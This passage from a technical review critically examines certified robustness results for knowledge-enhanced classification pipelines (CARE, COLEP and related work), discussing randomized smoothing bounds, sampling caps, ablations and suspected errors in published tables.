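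One cause may be that a rule exposes a class to attacks on other sensors. "Gorilla" depends on one sensor without rules, but on three if a gorilla must be a great ape and a great ape must be an ape. An attack that picks sensors at random reaches at least one of the three about 27% of the time at the 10% setting and 88% at the 50% setting.

Calculating the margin can weaken the certificate further, because the lowest output for the true class and the highest for a rival may require different sensor values. Suppose an attack leaves the gorilla sensor at 0.61 or more and the chimpanzee sensor at 0.55 or less. Without rules, "gorilla" is certified. Suppose we then add the rules that both animals are apes, with an ape sensor that the attack can move anywhere between 0.44 and 0.97. The lowest output for "gorilla" is now 0.41, with the ape sensor at its minimum, and the highest for "chimpanzee"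 is 0.55, with the ape sensor at its maximum, so "gorilla" is no longer certified.

The certificate has become weaker, even though these two rules can never reverse the order of the two classes, because the ape sensor's factor cancels when the classes are compared.

Exclusion rules can have the same effect. Suppose the rival is a macaque, with a sensor at 0.55 or less, and the attack can move the sensors for eight other species between almost zero and 0.15. If no animal can belong to two species, the lowest output for "gorilla" is 0.30, which occurs when all eight are high, and the highest output for "macaque" is 0.32, which occurs when all eight are low. The separate bounds overlap, even though no attacked image could produce both outputs and the gorilla is ahead in each case.

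Adding group sensors and hierarchy rules to the same example restores the certificate. Suppose the ape sensor is at least 0.91, the monkey sensor is at most 0.09, and the eight other species are split evenly between the two groups. The lowest output for "gorilla" is then 0.46, and the highest for "macaque" is below 0.01. The hierarchy rules make evidence that the animal is not a monkey count against "macaque", and the exclusion rules make that evidence also count in favour of "gorilla".

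Part of the drop in the ablation may come from looser bounds, which a certificate for the difference between two classes could avoid, so the ablation doesn't establish that a partial set of rules makes the pipeline easier to fool. The drop still matters to anyone who needs a certificate from the existing method, and for them using a few true rules may be worse than using none.

### Road signs and an entry above the cap

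The road-sign pipeline has 25 sensors, and its best result at radius 0.50 is 75.5%. At σ = 0.12, Yang and colleagues report 73.2% for the same radius, where plain smoothing certifies 0%. If this entry is accurate, it would be the clearest case of rules certifying what a single model can't.

The zero for plain smoothing is what the sampling cap predicts, since a radius of 0.50 is 4.17σ and the cap for 100,000 noisy copies is 3.81σ. But the pipeline's sensors have the same limit. Even if every noisy copy gets the right answer, the certified lower bound on a sensor's probability for a true statement can be no higher than this:

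| How the sensor's clean probability is bounded | Highest clean bound | Highest bound after an attack of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count, one sensor at 99.9% confidence | 0.99993 | 0.36 |
| Vote count, 25 sensors at 99.9% jointly | 0.99990 | 0.33 |
| Average score, empirical Bernstein bound, 25 sensors | 0.99975 | 0.25 |
| Average score, Hoeffding bound, 25 sensors | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| Average score with no allowance for sampling error | 1 | 1 |

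The calculation assumes 100,000 copies, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 and an attack that can reach every sensor. The second row fits the published description best, because Yang and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability among the sensors. In the worst case under those assumptions, every true statement is at 0.33 or less and every false one is at 0.67 or more.

Indication and exclusion rules can't raise the true class from there to above the 0.5 it needs to count as certified. Requiring exactly one class to be true doesn't help, because the wrong classes' sensors are all higher than the true class's. Rules that run in both directions add up log-odds that all count against the true class.

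A rule biased towards the class could raise the output above 0.5 even when every sensor is below 0.5. With two separate attributes that each imply "stop sign", three sensors at 0.33 give an output of 0.52. But the same two rules give 0.80 when all three sensors are at 0.5 and carry no information, so the certificate would come from the bias.

Several things could explain the 73.2%. About 650,000 unanimous copies per sensor would raise the lower bound to 0.5. The attack might reach only some of the sensors, as on PrimateNet, though it would have to leave the true class's sensor alone on most images. The entry might belong to a different noise level. Or the bounds might come from the raw average score, with no allowance for sampling error. A sensor whose average score was above 0.999985 would then pass, and networks often give scores that high on easy images. Using the raw average would contradict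 the stated confidence level and compare an uncorrected pipeline with a corrected baseline.

The formula in the paper doesn't resolve the question, because it assumes the smoothed probability is known exactly. *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, the code released with the paper, has a folder for the road-sign experiment, but its main README lists only where each experiment is. Until someone explains the entry, it is poor evidence that rules can certify radii beyond the cap. Entries at higher noise levels don't raise this doubt. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.50 is only 2σ, well below the cap on what each sensor could certify.

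### Words

The ten-word task uses ten words from Word50, a collection of images of five-letter words. The rules come from how each word is spelled. For example, if the word is "house", the first letter is "h" and the second is "o".

Letters suit this approach better than the shape and colour of a road sign, because each letter occupies its own part of the image. Suppose five letter sensors depend on separate pixels and each has a certified radius of R. An attacker must change each letter's pixels separately, so flipping all five sensors takes a total change of length at least √5 R, or about 2.2R. Yang and colleagues bound each sensor separately, which doesn't account for this combined change, so the certified radius is still R when the five sensors decide the word together.

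The benefit also depends on the vocabulary. "House" and "mouse" differ only in their first letter, so only the sensor for that letter can separate them. Ten words form 45 pairs that a system could confuse, while the full set of fifty forms 1,225. A result on ten words may therefore overstate how much the same rules would help with a larger vocabulary.

### Stock news

For stock news, the pipeline extracts information from text. Statements about a share price constrain one another. For example, if the price was 100 yesterday and 105 today, it can't have fallen. Here the attack changes the sensors' outputs directly rather than the text.

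The experiment therefore tests only the reasoning half of an end-to-end certificate. It assumes a limit on how far a change to the text could move each sensor's output.

Rules can offset such changes. Suppose two sensors each assign a probability of 0.90 to their statements, which must be both true or both false. If an attack lowers one of these probabilities to 0.40, the pipeline still gives both statements a probability of 0.86. If it lowers both to 0.40, the result is 0.31. The outcome again depends on how many sensors the attack is assumed to affect, and a single misleading sentence in an article could affect several.

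The same change in a sensor's output can also require input changes of different sizes. For a sensor smoothed with Gaussian noise, a fall from 0.90 to 0.40 takes an attack of size 1.53σ, while an equal fall from 0.99 to 0.49 takes 2.35σ. For a language model without smoothing, replacing one word might be enough for either. The results show how well the rules tolerate unreliable sensors, and they can't be compared with certified radii on images.

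### Attributes invented at random

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no attributes, so Yang and colleagues invented random ones and trained sensors to detect them. One such attribute might be true of the digits 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8 and false of the rest. The gains were small and mixed. *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline* includes a folder for the MNIST experiment but none for CIFAR-10.

These attributes can still separate the classes. If a coin flip decides whether each attribute applies to each class, any two classes differ on half of the attributes on average. With five attributes, about 1.4 of the 45 pairs of classes would match on every attribute, and with ten, such a match would be rare. Machine-learning researchers have long used similar schemes, called error-correcting output codes, so that several correct yes-or-no classifiers can make up for one that is wrong.

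But the invented attributes contain no knowledge about the images. The digits 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8 share no visible feature that the other digits lack. A sensor for this attribute has to learn to recognize each of the five digits, which is nearly the same task as classifying them, so it will tend to fail on the same noisy copies as the main classifier.

The limit on the combined radius also gives reason to expect small gains. With rules in both directions, attribute sensors that are no more robust than the class sensor can't extend the certified radius, and less robust ones shorten it.

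The random attributes also serve as a control for the other experiments, because they add sensors and rules without outside knowledge. Their small gains suggest that extra sensors alone don't explain the large gain on PrimateNet. The control is only partial, because the datasets differ and the attacks and baselines may differ too. Rerunning the PrimateNet experiment with the primates assigned to the seven groups at random, and the group sensors retrained to match, would isolate the value of the real taxonomy.

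## Experiments with approximate or tractable reasoning on larger rule sets

Yang and colleagues' image pipelines have about 25 sensors, and exact reasoning over many more can quickly become impractical. Zhang and colleagues built CARE for much larger rule sets. Their version for AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs in 50 classes, has 163 statements, and scoring every assignment one by one would take about 10⁴⁹ steps.

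The statements cover the 50 classes, 85 attributes such as "furry", and 28 groups such as "big cat". Of the rules, 1,562 link a class to an attribute, as in "a raccoon is furry", and 28 link a group to its members, as in "a big cat is a lion or a tiger". A main sensor classifies the animal, and a separate network detects each attribute.

### A graph network in place of exact reasoning

CARE approximates the Markov logic network with a graph convolutional network, a neural network whose nodes pass information along the edges of a graph. Each statement is a node, and an edge joins two statements that appear in the same rule. The graph network takes the sensors' probabilities and returns a corrected probability for every statement. Its running time grows with the number of edges instead of the number of assignments.

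Training alternates between two steps. One step holds the rule weights fixed and adjusts the graph network to minimise

KL(Q ‖ P) − η Σ log Q(correct value of statement i).

Q is the graph network's distribution over assignments, and P is the Markov logic network's. The first term is small when Q and P are close. The second term, whose weight η is between 0.2 and 0.6 on AwA2, rewards the graph network for giving a high probability to the correct value of each statement in the training data. The other step holds the graph network fixed and adjusts the rule weights.

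The graph network therefore learns from the true labels as well as from the rules. It is a trained classifier whose connections follow the rules, but it can learn to combine the sensors in ways the rules don't specify.

Q also treats the statements as independent, except that the class probabilities must add up to 1, and this can distort the result. Suppose two statements must be both true or both false, and both sensors output 0.5. Exact reasoning gives each statement a probability of 0.5. The closest independent distribution, by the measure in the formula, gives both a probability of 1 or both a probability of 0, because any other choice gives some probability to forbidden combinations.

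The AwA2 rules don't require an approximation if exactly one class is true. If we treat each class in turn as the true one, each attribute appears in at most one rule that could be broken, so it contributes a separate factor to the score. The 28 groups form a tree, which can be summed from the bottom up. With hard attribute rules, a class's score before the groups are counted is its odds from the main sensor times the probabilities of all its attributes.

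This exact score favors classes with fewer attributes. If every relevant sensor outputs 0.9, a class with 20 attributes keeps 12% of its score and a class with 40 keeps 1.5%. Attributes that a class lacks don't affect its score, so strong evidence of stripes doesn't count against an animal without them. A graph network trained on labels can correct both problems, which is a reason to suspect that part of CARE's gain comes from the labels.

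### One vote from the whole pipeline

To certify an image, Zhang and colleagues run all the sensors and the graph network on each noisy copy and count the final class as one vote. The whole pipeline can be the base classifier because, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note, randomized smoothing works for any classifier. Errors in the approximate reasoning may reduce the votes for the true class, but they can't invalidate the certificate.

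Unlike separate certificates for each sensor, this one doesn't have to cover combinations of outputs that no single altered image could produce. It also bounds only one probability, so it doesn't have to split the allowed failure probability among the sensors.

Duplicate evidence no longer inflates the margin either. Linking a sensor to an exact copy of itself changes no votes, so the margin and the radius stay the same.

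The drawback is that the certificate uses only the final vote share. Having to fool several sensors at once may make an attack harder, but this strengthens the certificate only to the extent that it has already made the votes more consistent. The number of samples also still limits the certified radius, to 3.20σ for the 10,000 copies used on AwA2. Running at least 86 networks on 10,000 copies of each of 500 images takes at least 430 million network runs for each noise level.

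### Certified accuracy on animal photographs

The table gives certified accuracy on AwA2 at σ = 1.00, in per cent. All the radii are below the cap.

| Method | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 59.6 | 40.8 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| Ensemble of six networks | 62.2 | 41.8 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| Adversarial training | 57.2 | 45.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |
| Consistency training | 54.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 31.6 |
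| Attribute labels without rules | 51.6 | 45.0 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| CARE | 87.0 | 78.2 | 61.8 | 56.0 |

At radius 2.0, CARE's lead over the best single network is almost 26 points, far more than the sampling error for 500 images. The CARE row takes the best of three main sensors at each radius, but this makes little difference at that radius. On their own, the three main sensors certify 22.8%, 34.0% and 36.0%. Inside the pipeline they certify 61.0%, 59.2% and 61.8%, so most of the result must come from the other sensors and how the graph network combines them.

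CARE already leads by 25 points at radius 0. Of the images it certifies there, 71% are still certified at radius 2.0, compared with 67% for consistency training. The pipeline therefore recognizes many more animals under heavy noise, but the images it recognizes are only slightly more likely to stay certified at radius 2.0.

CARE's tolerance of noise also changes which noise level works best. At radius 0.8, CARE certifies 75.0% of images with σ = 0.25 and 80.4% with σ = 1.00. For consistency training, the same increase in noise lowers the share certified from 58.2% to 45.6%. A single network usually has to give up accuracy at small radii to certify at large ones, and CARE gives up much less.

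### Extra labels, extra networks and rules

CARE's advantage could come from its attribute labels, its many networks or its rules. Zhang and colleagues ran controls for the first two on four datasets. One dataset contains PDF files, some malicious, and its ℓ0 radius is the number of yes-or-no features an attacker may change. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and radius | Best single model | Ensemble of six | Attribute labels without rules | CARE |
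|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, 2.0 | 36.0 | 26.8 | 34.0 | 61.8 |
| Word50, 0.5 | 24.8 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 73.6 |
| Road signs, 0.4 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| PDF malware, 7 features | 15.1 | 22.6 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

The control for attribute labels is one network trained to predict both the class and the attributes. Its certified accuracy on AwA2 at radius 2.0 is 34.0%, compared with 22.8% for plain noise training, so the labels may add about 11 points, and the pipeline adds another 28.

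This control doesn't use its attribute predictions to choose a class. They affect only the features that the network learns. The control therefore tests whether attribute labels improve training, but not whether combining attribute predictions would help without rules. Zhang and colleagues also trained it for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and the sensors for 30, which could have affected its score.

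The attribute labels add little information about individual photographs because AwA2 assigns attributes to whole classes, so every raccoon image has the same ones. Each of the 85 attribute sensors learns one way of dividing the animals into two groups, much like the random attributes Yang and colleagues invented for CIFAR-10. Repeating the AwA2 experiment with random divisions would test whether it matters that the attributes are real.

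#### The linear classifier

In Appendix D, Zhang and colleagues keep the sensors but replace the graph network with a linear classifier. This is closer to the needed test because the classifier can use every sensor's output. With the three main sensors, it certifies between 34.0% and 36.4% of AwA2 images at radius 2.0, far below CARE. They conclude that the reasoning component is necessary.

The results for the linear classifier with the plain main sensor match those for the attribute-label control to the last digit in all 30 nonzero entries across three noise levels. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other, and the two controls can't count as independent evidence.

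The linear classifier also scores below its main sensor in eight of nine comparisons at radius 0, even though it could match the sensor by copying the sensor's output and ignoring the attributes. With the plain sensor at σ = 1.00, it scores 51.6%, against 59.6% for the sensor alone. Better training should at least close that gap, so CARE's lead over this control overstates the value of the rules by an unknown amount.

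#### More networks and fewer sensors

Appendix E reports results for larger ensembles at σ = 0.50. At radius 1.0, three networks certify 46.4% of images and 30 networks certify 48.2%, while CARE with a plain main sensor certifies 66.4%. The 1.8-point gain from adding networks trained on the same labels can't explain CARE's higher result, and it is consistent with the limit on averaging in the variance formula.

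Another experiment uses only some of CARE's attribute and group sensors, chosen at random, together with their rules. These are the results at σ = 1.00 with the plain main sensor:

| Additional sensors | Radius 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 40.8% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 67.6% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| 30 | 76.8% | 61.0% | 40.8% |
| 50 | 81.8% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| 70 | 86.0% | 76.4% | 57.8% |
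| All | 87.0% | 78.2% | 61.0% |

Certified accuracy keeps rising well beyond the point where an ordinary ensemble levels off. Zhang and colleagues say ten additional sensors are enough to beat the baselines, but at radius 2.0 the version with ten scores below adversarial training, consistency training and the attribute-label control. Each step adds sensors, labels and rules together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

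A more direct test of the rules would keep all the sensors and train the same graph network with the rules scrambled. Exact reasoning without the label term would test the rules without a trained combiner. Until someone runs such tests, the AwA2 result is strong evidence that combining many attribute sensors helps, but weaker evidence that the rules do.

### Words, road signs and malware

For the full Word50 list, one sensor reads the whole word and five others read one letter each. There are 250 rules from words to letters and another 800 from three or more letters to a word. The 800 rules are valid because any three letters in their positions identify a single word on this list. A vocabulary with both "house" and "mouse" wouldn't have this property.

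Outside knowledge clearly helps here. CARE certifies 73.6% of words at radius 0.5, compared with 8.0% for plain training and 11.8% for the attribute-label control, which also learns the letters. Suppose each letter sensor is right on 80% of noisy copies, and the pipeline is right whenever at least three of the five letters are. Because the noise on separate letters is independent, the pipeline is right on 94% of copies. This raises the certified radius from 0.84σ to 1.57σ, a gain that certifying the letters separately would miss.

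However, the baselines are weak. All the Word50 networks have only two hidden layers, and the best single network certifies only 59.0% of words at radius 0, even at the lowest noise level. A more demanding comparison would be a system that reads the letters and looks up the nearest word in the list, which would use the same knowledge as CARE without a graph network.

On road signs, the lead at radius 0.4 is 1.1 points, or five of the 486 test images. The lead may be small partly because of the choice of attributes. Of the 20 attributes, 12 belong to only one sign in the dataset. For example, only the stop sign is an octagon, so the octagon sensor has the same labels as a stop-sign detector and adds little more than another ensemble member would.

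The road-sign results cast further doubt on the 73.2% that Yang and colleagues report at σ = 0.12 and radius 0.50. At the same setting, Zhang and colleagues report 0% for every method, including CARE, as expected from the sampling cap.

For the PDF files, Zhang and colleagues adapt smoothing to yes-or-no features by randomly replacing some of them. Their introduction compares CARE's 54.5% at radius 7 with 22.6% for the ensemble. The attribute-label control reaches 53.8%, four fewer files than CARE out of 615, so nearly all of the gain at this radius could come from the labels. At radii of 4, 5, 6 and 8, CARE leads the control by about four points, so the rules or the graph network may still help a little.

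### Attacking one sensor or all of them

Zhang and colleagues also tested CARE against actual attacks. Most of these target only the main sensor, and the researchers then ran the pipeline on the altered image. On AwA2 at σ = 1.00, CARE classifies 68.6% of images correctly after attacks of size 3.0, against 31.6% for the best baseline. This setup favours CARE, because the attack is not designed to fool the attribute sensors.

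On Word50 they also attack the word and letter sensors together. At σ = 0.25 and an attack size of 1.2, CARE's accuracy is 58.6%, down from 80.2% when they attack only the word sensor. That is still well above the 25.0% of the best single network, so CARE keeps an advantage even when the letters are attacked too.

At an attack size of 0.8, CARE's certified accuracy is 43.6%, and its accuracy under the joint attack is 74.2%. Its true accuracy under the worst attack of that size must lie between these values. The gap may be wide because the certificate is too pessimistic, the attack is too weak, or both.

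### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

*COLEP*, which Kang, Gürel and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, returns a set of possible classes instead of a single class. It uses conformal prediction, which scores how poorly the true class fits the model's output on each labelled calibration image. For 90% coverage, it picks a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. The prediction set for a new image contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

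If the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the prediction set contains the true class at least 90% of the time on average. An attack breaks this assumption. COLEP restores the guarantee by calculating the worst score each calibration image could have under an attack of a given size and setting the threshold from those scores. This usually makes the prediction sets larger.

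Unlike an ordinary certified radius, the guarantee concerns the true class of new, unlabeled images. But it holds only on average, so coverage could be much lower for a difficult class. A prediction set containing several animals also doesn't identify the right one.

#### Reasoning with circuits

COLEP's reasoning component consists of several probabilistic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications that calculate probabilities exactly. Each circuit handles one kind of knowledge, such as shape or border colour, and COLEP averages their results. The AwA2 version has four circuits and 187 rules. Kang and colleagues report that a forward pass takes 35.6 milliseconds if the sensors run in parallel, compared with 35.2 milliseconds for a single model.

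Running time is proportional to the circuit's size, but the circuit can be very large. The simple design in the paper has one multiplication node for every assignment. With 50 animal classes, it would need more than 10¹⁵ nodes, so the AwA2 version must use a more compact form.

In one of the paper's examples, an attack makes the main model give a speed-limit sign a stop-sign probability of 0.9, while the octagon sensor correctly outputs 0. With the weight of 1.5 used in the experiments, the rule "a stop sign is octagonal" lowers the stop-sign probability only to 0.67, so "stop sign" is still the more likely answer. The paper also lists "speed-limit signs are square" as a rule for its German road signs, although speed-limit signs in Germany are round.

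Like Yang and colleagues, Kang and colleagues certify each sensor first and then bound the reasoning. Their bound has a closed form, so it needs no search over combinations. When several classes share an attribute, however, the formula can use a sensor's upper limit in one sum and its lower limit in the other. No real attack could push the sensor to both limits at once, so the bound is valid but may be loose.

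#### When it should beat a single model

Kang and colleagues prove that COLEP is likely to have better coverage and accuracy than its main model if, on average, the reasoning raises the probability of the true class and lowers those of the wrong ones. Whether it does depends on how accurate the sensors are and how well the rules distinguish the classes. For example, if every sign were octagonal, the octagon rule would not help tell them apart.

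A rule that a class implies an attribute can't raise the probability of the true class, as the worked examples in the theory section showed, and the paper's formulas give the same result. Suppose the main model assigns the true class a probability of 0.80, and it and an attribute sensor each assign the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9 on 90% of images. A rule from the class to the attribute could then lower the 0.80 to 0.76. A reverse rule, from the attribute to the class, would raise it by at least 0.08 on average if every image of the class has the attribute. The theorem's condition therefore requires enough reverse rules, but all three rules the paper spells out for road-sign shapes run from the class to the attribute.

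The coverage theorem also needs a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration images, perfect accuracy on clean images and an average improvement of 0.1 in the probabilities, one of its error terms is about 6.7, and an error probability above 1 guarantees nothing. Kang and colleagues use 973 or 1,000 calibration images, so the case for COLEP on these datasets rests on their experiments.

#### Results under attack

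The main baseline is RSCP, which uses smoothing and conformal prediction on a single model. The table gives results under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with input changes of up to 0.25 and a coverage target of 90%.

| Dataset | RSCP coverage | RSCP set size | COLEP coverage | COLEP set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
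| AwA2 | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

COLEP's prediction sets are smaller than RSCP's by 10% on road signs, 28% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on AwA2, with slightly higher coverage. Its worst-case coverage guarantee is also higher. Colour rules helped most on road signs, which Kang and colleagues attribute to colours being easier to detect than shapes.

RSCP has no attribute sensors, so this comparison can't separate the value of the rules from that of the extra labels and networks. COLEP's lead over RSCP also doesn't show that it would beat two newer methods that don't use rules. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) builds robust prediction sets with smoothing, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) aims to do so with a single noisy copy per image.

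### Correcting wrong attributes

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) study systems that recognize attributes and then infer the class with a circuit learned from data. They prove that an attack can change the class probabilities by no more than the sum of its effects on the attributes. They conclude that the circuit is "free for robustness", meaning that it neither amplifies the attack nor removes any of it. If an attack shifts each of five attributes by 0.1, the bound allows the class probabilities to shift by 0.5.

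Their improved version works like an error-correcting code. Let d be the smallest number of attributes on which the typical members of two classes differ. The system then accepts up to

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. If an attack makes a red no-entry sign look blue, the combination "blue, circle, slash" can still count towards "no entry", as long as no other class is as close. In Word50, any two words differ in at least three letters, so this method could always correct one wrong letter. It corrects nothing when two classes differ in only one or two attributes.

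Chen and Zhao report better accuracy than earlier attribute-based models under three kinds of attack, along with a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. To prove that the new version is more robust, they compare upper bounds on how far each system's output can move. A lower upper bound makes greater robustness plausible, but the older system could still be more stable on a given image.

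### Certifying other kinds of joint decision

Manginas and colleagues also treat the networks and the reasoning as one system, but without smoothing. They join the networks and the circuit into one computational graph, which existing verification programs can analyse from the input image to the final probability. In a driving example, one network detects red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake for a red light or a car ahead, and to either brake or accelerate.

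They certify that the probability of satisfying these rules stays above one half under any small change to the image. This guarantees that the networks' answers are consistent, but not that they are correct. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, the answers still satisfy both rules.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify decisions about an image and a text together, without logical rules. Their example is a safety filter for memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but hateful together. They prove that separate certificates for the image and the text can't in general be combined into one for the joint decision, because the worst-case classifier can trade evidence from one input against evidence from the other.

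Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces words or word fragments, called tokens, in the text. It then calculates the worst case for both together. On 100 memes that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token, compared with 3.99 when smoothing only the image. The joint method certified an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for text smoothing alone.

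These radii are hard to compare with the others in this field because the filter doesn't use a majority vote. It flags a meme if the probability that a noisy copy is classified as "unsafe" is above 0.0046%, or about one in 22,000. With σ = 1, a meme with half its noisy copies classified as "unsafe" has an image radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. The low threshold makes it harder for an attacker to hide an unsafe meme, but it could also flag many harmless ones.

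The result about separate certificates applies when one model interprets both inputs. A pipeline could instead have some sensors that read only the image and others that read only the text. Bounding each sensor and then the reasoning would still give a valid certificate, because the calculation assumes the worst case for both attacks at once. A sensor that detects hateful combinations of image and text would need the joint method of Delattre and colleagues.
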